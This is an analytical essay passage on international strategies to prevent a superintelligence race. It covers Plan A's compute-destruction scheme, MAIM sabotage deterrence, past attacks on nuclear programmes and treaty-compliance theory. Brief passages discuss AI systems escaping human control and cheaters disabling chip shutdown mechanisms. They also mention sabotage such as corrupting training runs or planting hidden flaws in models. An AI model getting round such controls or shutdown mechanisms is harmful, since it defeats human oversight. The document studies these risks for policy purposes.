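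One of the plan's writers conceded that the case for Chinese agreement would be much weaker if China caught up, or if its leaders did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The writer argued that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the country that is behind usually gains most from one. This is plausible, but it means that a change that makes one government keener on a deal will often make the other less keen. Friedman similarly objects that the concessions most attractive to China are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. For both governments to want the deal at once, the leading country probably has to fear losing control of AI more than it values its lead, and the scenario assumes that the American government does.

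Friedman reports that the plan's writers individually put the chance of adoption at between 3% and 15%, and that they see about a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of adoption when he discussed the plan with Lawfare. The recommendation may still be a good one despite these odds, because every alternative may be worse or just as unlikely. But a government that took these estimates seriously would also prepare for having no agreement.

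### Mutually assured compute destruction

Auditors can report cheating but cannot stop it. Mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) would let each government stop the other from cheating without anyone's permission.

Under the plan, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China puts its own in Canada, within reach of American forces. The host countries receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. Forethought also describes chips that run only while they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government.

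If China discovers that the United States is training a forbidden model in Mongolia, it stops sending the messages and destroys the data centres. Without the messages, the American chips should shut down. The United States can then destroy the Chinese data centres in Canada in the same way. If the deal ends for some other reason, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys its own chips to prevent the United States from getting them. The plan also places chip factories and robots in special economic zones that the rival can attack, so that neither country can quickly rebuild.

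Each country would keep a reserve of chips in cold storage, out of its rival's reach and in proportion to what it owned before the deal. The United States would have 80% of these reserves, China 8% and everyone else 12%. If the deal collapsed and the two sides destroyed each other's working chips, the reserves would survive and the balance of compute would return to roughly where it started.

The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls MACD a version of MAIM. Under MACD, however, the two governments agree in advance to make themselves vulnerable. Friedman thinks this vulnerability could cause a conflict, because a country with defenceless data centres might feel that it has to strike first, whereas one whose nuclear forces can survive a first attack has time to check that an alarm is real. Friedman also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient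 locations, although both are sovereign countries with a say in the matter.

### Compute built up under the deal

Forethought's main objection is that Plan A would make the collapse of the deal much more dangerous, because the plan holds back software while the world builds enormous data centres. After the hundredfold increase in compute by 2033, the plan allows roughly another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040.

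A country that broke away would also have a stock of banned algorithms ready to use, since companies have to publish their discoveries even if the Consortium then forbids them. By the 2030s many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try to start an intelligence explosion. A government that feared one of them was about to do so might start its own to avoid coming second.

How much the build-out adds to the danger depends on what would have happened without it. If an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could add little to that risk. But the plan could create the danger it is meant to prevent in another case Forethought considers, where a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%.

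The AI Futures Project proposed MACD to address this problem, which Forethought had raised in comments on a draft of the plan. Forethought doubts that MACD would work quickly enough. If an intelligence explosion takes days, a government that needs several days to confirm a violation will act too late. A cheater could copy its models and algorithms to another site before the attack, send troops to defend its data centres, or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in the chips. A third AI power would make MACD even harder to carry out. If some European data centres were within China's reach but not America's, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

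A government might also decide not to strike at all. Nuclear deterrence relies on fear of retaliation to prevent attacks, but under MACD the same fear could keep a government from punishing a cheater, because it would lose its own data centres in return. It would also lose most of its physical economy if the war extended to factories and robots. Destruction would not improve China's chances in the race that followed either, because its compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

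This seems to be the most serious weakness in MACD. The threat is believable only while leaders on both sides think a fast intelligence explosion would be worse than economic ruin, and they would have to keep thinking so through several changes of government. As a possible remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. Automatic retaliation would be more credible, but people would have less chance to stop it after a false alarm.

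Forethought would instead begin by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could easily allow more chips later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres they had already built. The argument is persuasive about hardware, but software progress is also hard to reverse, because nobody can take back an algorithm once a covert project has copied it. A covert project cannot copy a data centre, which is partly why the AI Futures Project chose to expand compute. Larger models can also reason in readable text, which makes them easier to supervise than smaller models that reason in a form people cannot read.

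In the discussion of its announcement, the AI Futures Project counted a version of the plan that relies mainly on restricting compute among about five that could compete with its own. One of Plan A's supplements recommends building more data centres only if covert projects are a serious concern and both verification and MACD are reliable. If Forethought is right about MACD, these conditions count against building them.

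### Disputes short of destruction

Governments will disagree about many things besides cheating. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI learn new skills while in use. The method could be very valuable, but safety checks examine a model before its release, and a model that keeps learning could change afterwards. Chinese regulators consider the method acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries. The Consortium generally bans whatever most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

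*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that such an arrangement lacks the main thing an international agreement should provide, a procedure for settling disputes. The World Trade Organization, for example, has one that is meant to settle disputes by more than the members' relative strength. Governments would be reluctant to put their economies at a rival's mercy without first knowing how the two would resolve disagreements. The critique raises the possibility of "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It also argues that a procedure would probably be hard to add, since two members can deadlock and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

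One of the plan's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and had chosen to let governments handle cases as they arose. The writer argued that research transparency and MACD would still be a significant improvement on the present, and invited better proposals. The critic answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from joining, because they would worry that a rival might use MACD for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For instance, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' data centres.

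The critic is right about the gap, but it is hard to fill. Even under MIRI's more formal draft, a founder's veto would leave the two governments bargaining much as they do in Plan A. A formal procedure would probably help most with disputes like the one over continual learning, where both governments could safely wait for a ruling.

The United States and China could not wait if one of them suspected that an intelligence explosion had begun. The critic points out that radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, and that each side knows the other can detect one too. An intelligence explosion may give no clear signal. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree, and by the late 2030s those experts might have less than a day to reach a conclusion.

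## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to superintelligence, and they want governments to turn this danger into a standoff in which nobody tries to build it. Under MAIM, governments would have to judge a rival's progress without the auditors that Plan A places in each country's data centres.

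Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates two claims. The first is a forecast that states will use sabotage, or the threat of it, to stop one country from building superintelligence alone. The second is advice that governments should encourage such a standoff because it is the safest option they are likely to have. Someone could accept the forecast and still think the standoff too dangerous to encourage.

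### Why states would threaten sabotage

A state's superintelligence project threatens other states whether or not that state can control the result. A state in control of superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way to disable its opponents' nuclear forces. If it lost control, the system could endanger people everywhere, including in allied countries. Promises would do little to calm these fears. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise that its superintelligence was for peaceful purposes.

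States would watch most closely for what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, the fully automated AI research that could set off an intelligence explosion. A country that started one might turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals could not overcome. It would also give AI systems wide freedom to design their successors, with very little human oversight.

A state that wanted to stop such a project would begin with espionage and then climb an "escalation ladder". The lower steps are covert, such as interfering with a training run so that the model performs worse. Open cyberattacks come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres and finally by broader hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. Starting with mild steps gives the other government a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those steps are enough.

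Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are now easy to sabotage. The largest data centres give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Developers could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money they need to compete.

Without safeguards, threats of sabotage could easily lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to tell each other what they would attack and how, and to put data centres where an attack would kill few civilians. Governments would also need ways to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

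### Coordination without a treaty

MAIM has no text to negotiate or ratify, so governments could begin it sooner than a treaty ban or Plan A. Hendrycks and Khoja say its minimal forms need no new treaty, although more stable forms would include verification and enforcement. But even a minimal form works only if rivals cooperate on matters a treaty would normally settle.

The American and Chinese governments need a similar understanding of what would provoke an attack. If American officials do not know which activities China considers intolerable, they cannot avoid those activities, and a Chinese attack would look like the start of a war. Each government also has to believe that it would be safe if it avoided the activities the other considers intolerable, because otherwise it has nothing to gain by holding back.

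Rivals also have to leave their projects visible and vulnerable. According to Delaney, a government that preferred MAIM would build data centres in remote places, away from critical infrastructure, and would deliberately stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was happening and cyberattacks would work. This is a large sacrifice by the measure of depth, because the government would have to leave its most valuable technology exposed without a negotiated deal, unlike in Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction. Weak security could also help terrorists to steal models.

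A victim of sabotage would then have to show restraint. MIRI's draft treaty specifies in advance when others may use force against a party, but under minimal MAIM the victim has to work out for itself that the attacker wanted only to stop one project. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will come to accept such attacks as self-defence, because a bid for total dominance can itself be considered an act of war. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), an early commentary from the American research organisation RAND, describes the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". If officials in the country under attack agree, they will probably want to retaliate.

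Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, objects that a state needs information about its rival's projects before it can make a believable threat against them. Without that information, a state might have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI until its rival let inspectors in, which Abecassis says appears to be unprecedented.

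### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Neither could gain by attacking first, so the threat of retaliation discouraged the use of nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival that is still developing advanced AI, before it has used the technology against anyone.

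Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD made both countries safer from a first strike, whereas MAIM would keep each permanently ready to carry one out.

A formal model shows how much the ability to retaliate matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. Let π be the probability that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of acting. A state is indifferent between striking and waiting when the value of victory, V, satisfies

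πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which gives V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose a state would lose 5 units by striking and another 100 if its enemy retaliated. With a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, it would strike for a prize worth more than about 17 units, but with a 10% chance the prize would have to be worth more than 950. Submarines and other weapons that can survive an attack make a first strike much less attractive because they reduce the chance of disarming the enemy.

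In the model, the race to AGI lacks the protection that the threat of retaliation provides between nuclear powers. If the leader succeeds, it dominates the other country completely, and nobody can retaliate. If the leader loses control of its AI, the other country suffers the disaster too. Waiting is therefore unsafe for both countries, and the prospect of a worse disaster does not restrain them as it would in a nuclear standoff. MAIM is meant to restrain them by adding a penalty, sabotage, before anyone reaches AGI. The model's result depends on the assumption that the winner takes everything, but MAIM also depends on leaders believing much the same thing.

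Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD, and say critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation. A state could sabotage a project whenever it felt threatened, without having been attacked. The threat could also deter a developer who would never find out who was responsible for the sabotage. MAIM would not have to last as long as MAD, only for some years, until governments could move to a system they could verify better.

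This answers the complaint that MAIM lacks the features of MAD, but it also means that MAD's success is little evidence that MAIM would work. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, yet fear of nuclear retaliation did not keep other countries from building them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, China in 1964 and North Korea in 2006. Past attacks on weapons programmes are a better guide to whether governments can prevent development by force.

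### Three attacks on nuclear programmes

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but scholars disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb. The political scientist Richard Betts found no evidence that it did and thought the attack might have sped up the programme. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied the Iraqi programme in detail, concluded that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led it to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb, but the Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped it.

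Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to Abecassis, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. American officials told the *New York Times* in 2012 that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, but some outside experts doubted this because Iran's production of enriched uranium had kept rising. Iran replaced the broken machines and by late 2013 had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as before the attack. It removed most of them only under the 2015 nuclear deal.

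The attacks of June 2025 were much larger. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists, and American aircraft and missiles then struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In an early assessment that leaked within days, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the attacks had set Iran's nuclear program back a few months. In July, the Pentagon's spokesman said the delay was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

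Hostilities resumed after the ceasefire, and in March 2026, in a further conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. States therefore already treat data centres as military targets, although these attacks were not meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison supports their forecast, because it shows that governments do attack technologies they fear. It gives much less support to the hope that the threat of attack will make a government stop. Iraq and Iran both continued the forbidden work, and outsiders found it harder to see what they were doing. Neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do.

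A short delay could matter more in AI than it did in Iran. One critique of Plan A puts the American lead over China at about eight months, so an attack that delayed the United States by a year could put China ahead. This would make sabotage tempting to a government that only wanted to win. The United States could not easily tell whether China had attacked out of fear or ambition, and would have good reason to resume work as fast as possible.

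### Attacks the superpowers decided against

The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking the early nuclear programmes of major rivals, but neither did so. Around 1950 some American officers and officials favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but President Truman's government rejected the idea. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about restraining China's programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China. In 1969, after fighting on their border with China, Soviet officials asked the Americans how they would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites.

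Hendrycks and colleagues mention the American plans against China, which show that leaders take preventive attack seriously. But the final decisions count against their forecast. In the cases most like a contest between the United States and China, the stronger country always accepted its rival's bomb. Attacking could have started a major war, and China could have rebuilt what it lost.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that the stakes were lower in 1964, when China was about to acquire a few bombs and the United States had thousands. A government that expects superintelligence to end its independence has more reason to take risks. This is reasonable, but leaders would have to be confident of the danger in advance. They could also try to catch up instead of attacking, as the Soviet Union did when it spied on the American bomb project and built its own bomb. Delaney notes that China might likewise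 expect to follow closely behind the United States in AI, perhaps by stealing models, and so see no need for an attack.

### Seeing the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would probably misjudge each other's progress. They would count chips and data centres, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Development is also spread over many laboratories and sites, and China's close control of its society makes its companies harder to infiltrate.

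Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and recommend an attack. They might also miss a new model design that lets China build superintelligence. If each government knows that the other may attack on thin evidence, each has a reason to attack first. Spies sent to monitor a project can also steal its methods, so the monitoring that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on could speed up the race.

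Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect better communication and inspection to reduce the number of mistakes. MAIM would not be responsible for every danger of the race, but governments would have to adopt a policy of readiness to attack before the inspections existed.

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The other state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor and communicate that line. The deterring state must also have a credible ability and will to respond. The threatened loss must exceed the gain, and the other government must care about losses at all.

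In this account, MAIM's clearest red line, an intelligence recursion, comes too late. AI systems that can do ordinary software development under human direction may be nearly able to do AI research alone, so a government could cross the line with little warning. It could also approach the line by automating a little more research each month, which would give its rival no obvious moment to respond. An earlier line based on what models can do would be hard to draw, since even developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities.

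Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to intervene. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. They add that a mild act of sabotage could make a red line clear if talks failed to do so.

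Cyberattacks are an imperfect comparison because they can be easier to notice than a recursion. Vague red lines may work well when the forbidden act is obvious afterwards, as when a country's power grid fails, even if the country is unsure who did it. But a recursion could take place inside buildings that look the same from outside, and by the time its effects were obvious, the other country might be unable to respond. The estimate of months also depends on the available computing power. Forethought put the time at a day or less for the enormous data centres that Plan A would allow by 2040.

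Abecassis would move the red line back to things inspectors can see, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. Governments could enforce this line more easily, but it would forbid much more AI development. MAIM's prohibitions would then be close to those in MIRI's treaty.

### Stopping a project or only delaying it

Even a government that detected a dangerous project in time might be unable to stop it. The RAND commentators argue, in Mazarr's summary, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack could also use it to prevent the attack. Abecassis adds that developers whose training run has been corrupted can return to a saved copy of the model. A worm like Stuxnet would not spread easily across different kinds of chips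 owned by different companies, and operators could switch off the power when they noticed it.

Delaney gives some reasons to think sabotage could achieve more. AI chips are still concentrated in relatively few places, and underground or scattered data centres would be slow and expensive to build. China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or just claim to have done so, which would make the US military hesitate to trust them. At the extreme, a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics and power grids across the United States and set AI back by years. Threatening this would be a very strong deterrent, but it would mean threatening to start a nuclear war.

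Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat gives a government enough reason to stop. A successful attack would take away only the programme that the government would give up by stopping, and the attack might fail. A threat of sabotage alone may therefore deter very little. Abecassis thinks states would also have to threaten wider punishment, which would be more likely to lead to war.

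Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its projects, leaving less for research, and might avoid the riskiest methods if those were the most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning and fortified its data centres, other states would at least know its intentions. These are real benefits, but they fall short of deterrence. A government that has confirmed its rival is racing behind strong defences is in a worse position than when the data centres were vulnerable.

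Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, Delaney gives about a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then about a 60% chance that the United States will back down and avoid a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25%. These figures are one analyst's judgement, useful mainly for showing that MAIM can fail at three separate points, even if each step is more likely than not to succeed.

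### Games and models of sabotage

No government has faced this choice, so analysts have turned to formal models and role-playing games. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Each player in such a game does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. In Root's version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

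Root then adds to the model powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable, even repeated rounds, although players who expect to meet again can often keep each other cooperative by threatening to retaliate later. The prospects improve when the model includes growing dangers to everyone, such as misuse or loss of control, because these could create conditions for cooperation.

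The result agrees with MAIM's forecast that states would resort to sabotage. It gives less support to MAIM's advice, which relies on the threat of sabotage being so credible that nobody needs to carry it out. In the basic model, the countries carry out the sabotage and both end up worse off.

Role-playing exercises have had similar outcomes. Abecassis reports that players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and that both projects continued more slowly. Even military strikes had not halted AI development in the exercises he had encountered. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the front-runner from deploying its AI. Players do not risk their own cities, so games may overstate how willing real leaders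 would be to attack.

Leaders' beliefs would probably matter more than the technology itself. According to the newsletter Import AI, Burdette and Demelash find in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the danger of preventive war is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the first country to get it will stay ahead. MAIM's supporters want governments to take these possibilities seriously. If governments do, the threat of sabotage will become more believable, but preventive war will also become more likely.

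American strategists are beginning to consider sabotage from the attacker's point of view. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that policymakers simulate an American effort to block a Chinese AGI project, including when to begin and by what means. It also advises opening diplomatic channels with China on AI. The report warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither a single event nor visible to outsiders, which would leave players in the simulation unsure when to act.

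### Protecting data centres instead

Several RAND researchers would give the United States and China less reason to attack each other and make any attack less likely to succeed. Mazarr proposes that the two formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would keep its AI close to the other's level and watch the other's progress. Most importantly, each would hide, disperse and defend its data centres and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient, inspired by the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry.

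This plan requires less of a rival than MAIM does, because a country can protect its own data centres whatever the other side decides. As Mazarr admits, the promise not to attack would be worth little by itself, because the two governments distrust each other.

Mazarr's argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no country ever has a sudden chance to dominate the others. If it does, states have little reason to attack, and protecting data centres eases tensions between them. But if progress is sudden, that protection would shield a project that might be about to escape human control.

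The two approaches require opposite decisions about how to build data centres, and governments and companies are making those decisions now. A country that dispersed and hardened its data centres could not quickly expose them again if AI progress sped up. Its rivals would also have fewer mild ways to respond. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles.

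## Two objections to arguing from treaty history

Supporters of the AI plans often cite Cold War agreements as evidence that rival governments can restrain themselves. Sceptics reply that governments kept those agreements mainly because doing so was easy, so the record makes a demanding agreement on AI look more achievable than it is. Many supporters think history instead makes an agreement look too unlikely, because frightened governments accept terms they would have refused a year earlier.

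### Promises that cost little

Researchers who study treaties have often found that states comply with them even when nobody threatens to punish violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept this finding but doubt that it applies to more demanding treaties. They compare these researchers to a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

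Governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so good compliance may only show that they avoided deeper treaties, which are harder to comply with.

To see why depth matters, suppose two rivals agree to equal cuts in their weapons. Each unit of cuts is worth 2 points a year to each country while both comply. A country that cheats for a year gains a bonus equal to the square of the agreed cut, because secret weapons are worth much more against a rival that has given up most of its own. When the rival finds out, it suspends the treaty for some years, and both lose the benefits.

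| Agreed cut | Yearly benefit to each country | Gain from cheating once | Years of suspension needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | 81 | 5 |

The largest cut is worth nine times as much as the smallest, but cheating on it is 81 times as profitable. Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% tariff cut. Even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than 37.19%, because governments in the model care less about later losses.

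Downs and colleagues argue that most arms control agreements required little of countries that they would not have done anyway. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the two countries increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer appears to have required more, but most of the emissions cuts came before governments ratified it.

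The INF Treaty and START I were deeper. START I cut the warheads it covered by about 40%. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these treaties as evidence against their argument, because the Soviet political system was disappearing and nobody can say what the Soviet Union would have built without them. MIRI's draft relies on both treaties. They show that rivals can accept large cuts and intrusive inspections, but both came while one rival was changing rapidly.

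When governments did deepen their cooperation, they usually strengthened enforcement too. The trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization authorised sanctions only once. The new organisation covered more difficult issues, and its members could retaliate unless every member voted against it. Rules on oil pollution from tankers followed a similar course. For more than twenty years, ships discharged at least three times the legal limit. From 1978 governments required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Almost all owners complied. Inspectors could also check a tank much more easily than a discharge at sea, and AI plans regulate chips for a similar reason.

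A ban on superintelligence would be very deep for any government that thinks it could control the technology. It also raises a problem that the tariff model leaves out. Suspending a treaty punishes a cheater only if the cheater still needs the other country's cooperation, and a country that controls a superintelligence might not, so punishment would have to come before the project succeeded. MIRI's draft and Plan A both allow for this, by permitting attacks on forbidden projects or by leaving data centres exposed to them. This answers the objection from Downs and colleagues, but it also means that treaties that worked without such threats offer little support for the plans.

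People arguing from treaty history can also understate how much enforcement past treaties had. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that some US-Soviet agreements had no formal enforcement provisions, but each government still expected to be punished for a dramatic violation.

### Breaches that nobody planned

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) defend the more hopeful account that Downs and colleagues later attacked. They argue that governments seldom set out to break a treaty. Violations more often happen because the wording is ambiguous, the government cannot do what it promised, or the necessary changes take longer than expected. Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help, so threatening them would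 have achieved little.

An ambiguous treaty can let a government do much of what it wants while claiming to comply. In the 1980s the United States wanted to develop missile defences in space, although the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty prohibited tests of their components. A special legal unit in the Pentagon approved each test, usually because the equipment was too weak to count as a component. The unit's rules were secret, and outsiders could not necessarily see the technical limits they relied on. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted the same explanation from Moscow. An AI agreement would create many similar openings. For example, a laboratory could describe forbidden research into more efficient training as work to make existing models cheaper to run.

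Chayes and Chayes also think that a shallow treaty can be a useful beginning. The 1985 ozone convention required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to eliminate them by the same date. Chayes and Chayes argue that officials can discover new interests during negotiations, as they prepare their positions and listen to other countries. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses weak first steps, but it does not show that later steps will need no enforcement. Downs and colleagues would expect the need for enforcement to grow as the treaty deepened.

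The two pairs of claims are hard to test against each other because, as Chayes and Chayes concede, nobody can measure how well states generally comply. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it isn't obvious how to turn that record into a percentage. They suggest asking instead whether compliance is good enough for the treaty to achieve its purpose. Just as American police tolerate drivers who go slightly above the speed limit, the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for years despite a Soviet radar that clearly violated it.

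Plan A has a tolerance of this kind, because it is designed to work even if more than 1% of AI chips escape the search. The margin would shrink if better algorithms made each hidden chip more useful. Innocent breaches would also be more dangerous under an AI agreement than under the ozone treaty. A government that was slow to find its chips could appear to be cheating, and its rivals might respond by attacking a data centre.

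### Agreeing on the danger but not the terms

Friedman's main objection to Plan A would apply even if each government could detect every violation. The United States and China could both fear a catastrophe and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sees the best research, who sets the limits on AI and who inspects facilities with military uses. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington might refuse to allow that. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would probably see it as an attempt to hold China back.

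Suppose the United States would reject any deal that left it less than six months ahead, and China would reject any that left it more than three months behind. No lead would satisfy both governments, and better inspections would not help. They could agree only if at least one changed its mind about what it needed, for example if American leaders became frightened enough to accept a two-month lead.

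Plan A expects growing alarm to produce such a change. Friedman doubts that alarm would be enough in China's case, because Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international body that examined their research and restricted their armed forces. Friedman also thinks the plan assumes each government has the other's strengths. An American president would need cooperation from Congress, the courts and private companies to reorganise the country's data centres. The Chinese Communist Party can direct companies more easily, but it would have to accept independent audits and disclose military-linked work truthfully.

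Friedman would start with narrow, easily reversed obligations, such as crisis hotlines, advance notifications, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and limited inspections of civilian data centres. China might get some relief from export controls in return. These steps seem much more achievable than Plan A, but they would do much less to prevent a race. They would be useful if governments had many years to strengthen them, as with the ozone treaties. In Plan A's scenario, superintelligence is about a year away when negotiations begin. Friedman therefore gives strong reasons not to expect the full deal, but offers no other way to get the same protection in the same time.

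Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree that traditional arms control is "ill-suited" to AGI. Their collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, was commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Two of the contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argue that inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the country's other military forces. To check how a country uses an AI model, however, inspectors might need its algorithms and training data, which could reveal both military weaknesses and commercial secrets. They say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, and they reject the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

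Instead, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, perhaps through separate hardware or technical markers. Rockets offer a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union first deployed long-range missiles and satellite launchers in similar ways, but by the 1970s they had put the missiles in underground silos and kept the launchers above ground. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since membership could bring government contracts and access to markets closed to outsiders.

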